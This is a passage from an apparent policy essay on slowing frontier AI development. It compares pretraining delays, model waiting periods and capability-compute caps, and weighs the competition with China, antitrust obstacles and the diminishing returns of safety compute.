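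The group's forecasts suggest that some of the measures gain far more time than others. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay and of waiting periods during which a lab may not use a new model to develop stronger ones.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
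| A 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The estimates use different milestones and come from a group that favours compute caps, so they aren't an independent comparison. But Gan's formula gives some support for the last row, since it implies that cutting capability research from 66 to 15 percent would lengthen an 18-month period by about nine months.

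The gap between the top and bottom rows makes sense even without a forecast, because a lab that postpones one run can continue all its other experiments. A pause would save more time if it stopped those experiments too, but it would then need the same kind of checks on compute use that a cap needs.

A government could combine the approaches. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on research compute for dangers that could appear suddenly, and a progressive tax below the cap for harms that grow more gradually. A lab with an unusually valuable project could pay the tax and go ahead, though the richest labs could pay it most easily.

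### China, competition law and diminishing returns

A slowdown in the United States could allow Chinese developers to catch up. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A cap that delayed American companies by a year would erase that lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace.

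If American AI development slowed, China's might slow too. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could also speed up again if China came close. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the lead, since a model gives the United States hardly any lead if China steals it soon after its release.

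Under Gan's formula, if a lab cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute, as the AI Futures Project's minimums would require, the 18-month period would lengthen by about 15 months. That is more than the year the group thinks is available. But the group expects the published safety research to advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That would raise the effective share to 10 percent and reduce the delay to about 10 months, which is within that year.

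Amodei would accept a smaller slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any national lead would last, so the United States would need an agreement with China.

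Competition law is an obstacle mainly to voluntary limits that labs agree on together. If three competing labs agreed to hold capability research to 20 percent of compute, they would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which could bring an antitrust case. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. He is right about anything a company does alone, including publishing its compute use, but a shared cap is legally riskier.

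A cap imposed by law would avoid that problem, though it isn't clear that the US government already has the power to impose one. AI Futures Project thinks the government could make companies slow down now with little preparation, but accepts that some measures may need Congress. A commenter on the project's blog argued that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or limits on capabilities.

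Extra safety compute also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about 21 percent, and raising it fivefold to 25 percent speeds it up by 62 percent. But the same square root applies to capability research, so a lab loses little by giving up its least useful experiments. Cutting the capability share from 50 to 45 percent slows that research by only about 5 percent.

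Real safety teams might run into limits sooner than the formula implies if they are short of staff or good experiments. A quarter of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 425,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,400 per safety researcher if OpenAI had 300 of them. Raising the minimum in steps would give labs time to hire and train people. A lab that still couldn't use its full share could give compute to outside safety nonprofits, which the AI Futures Project would count toward the minimum.
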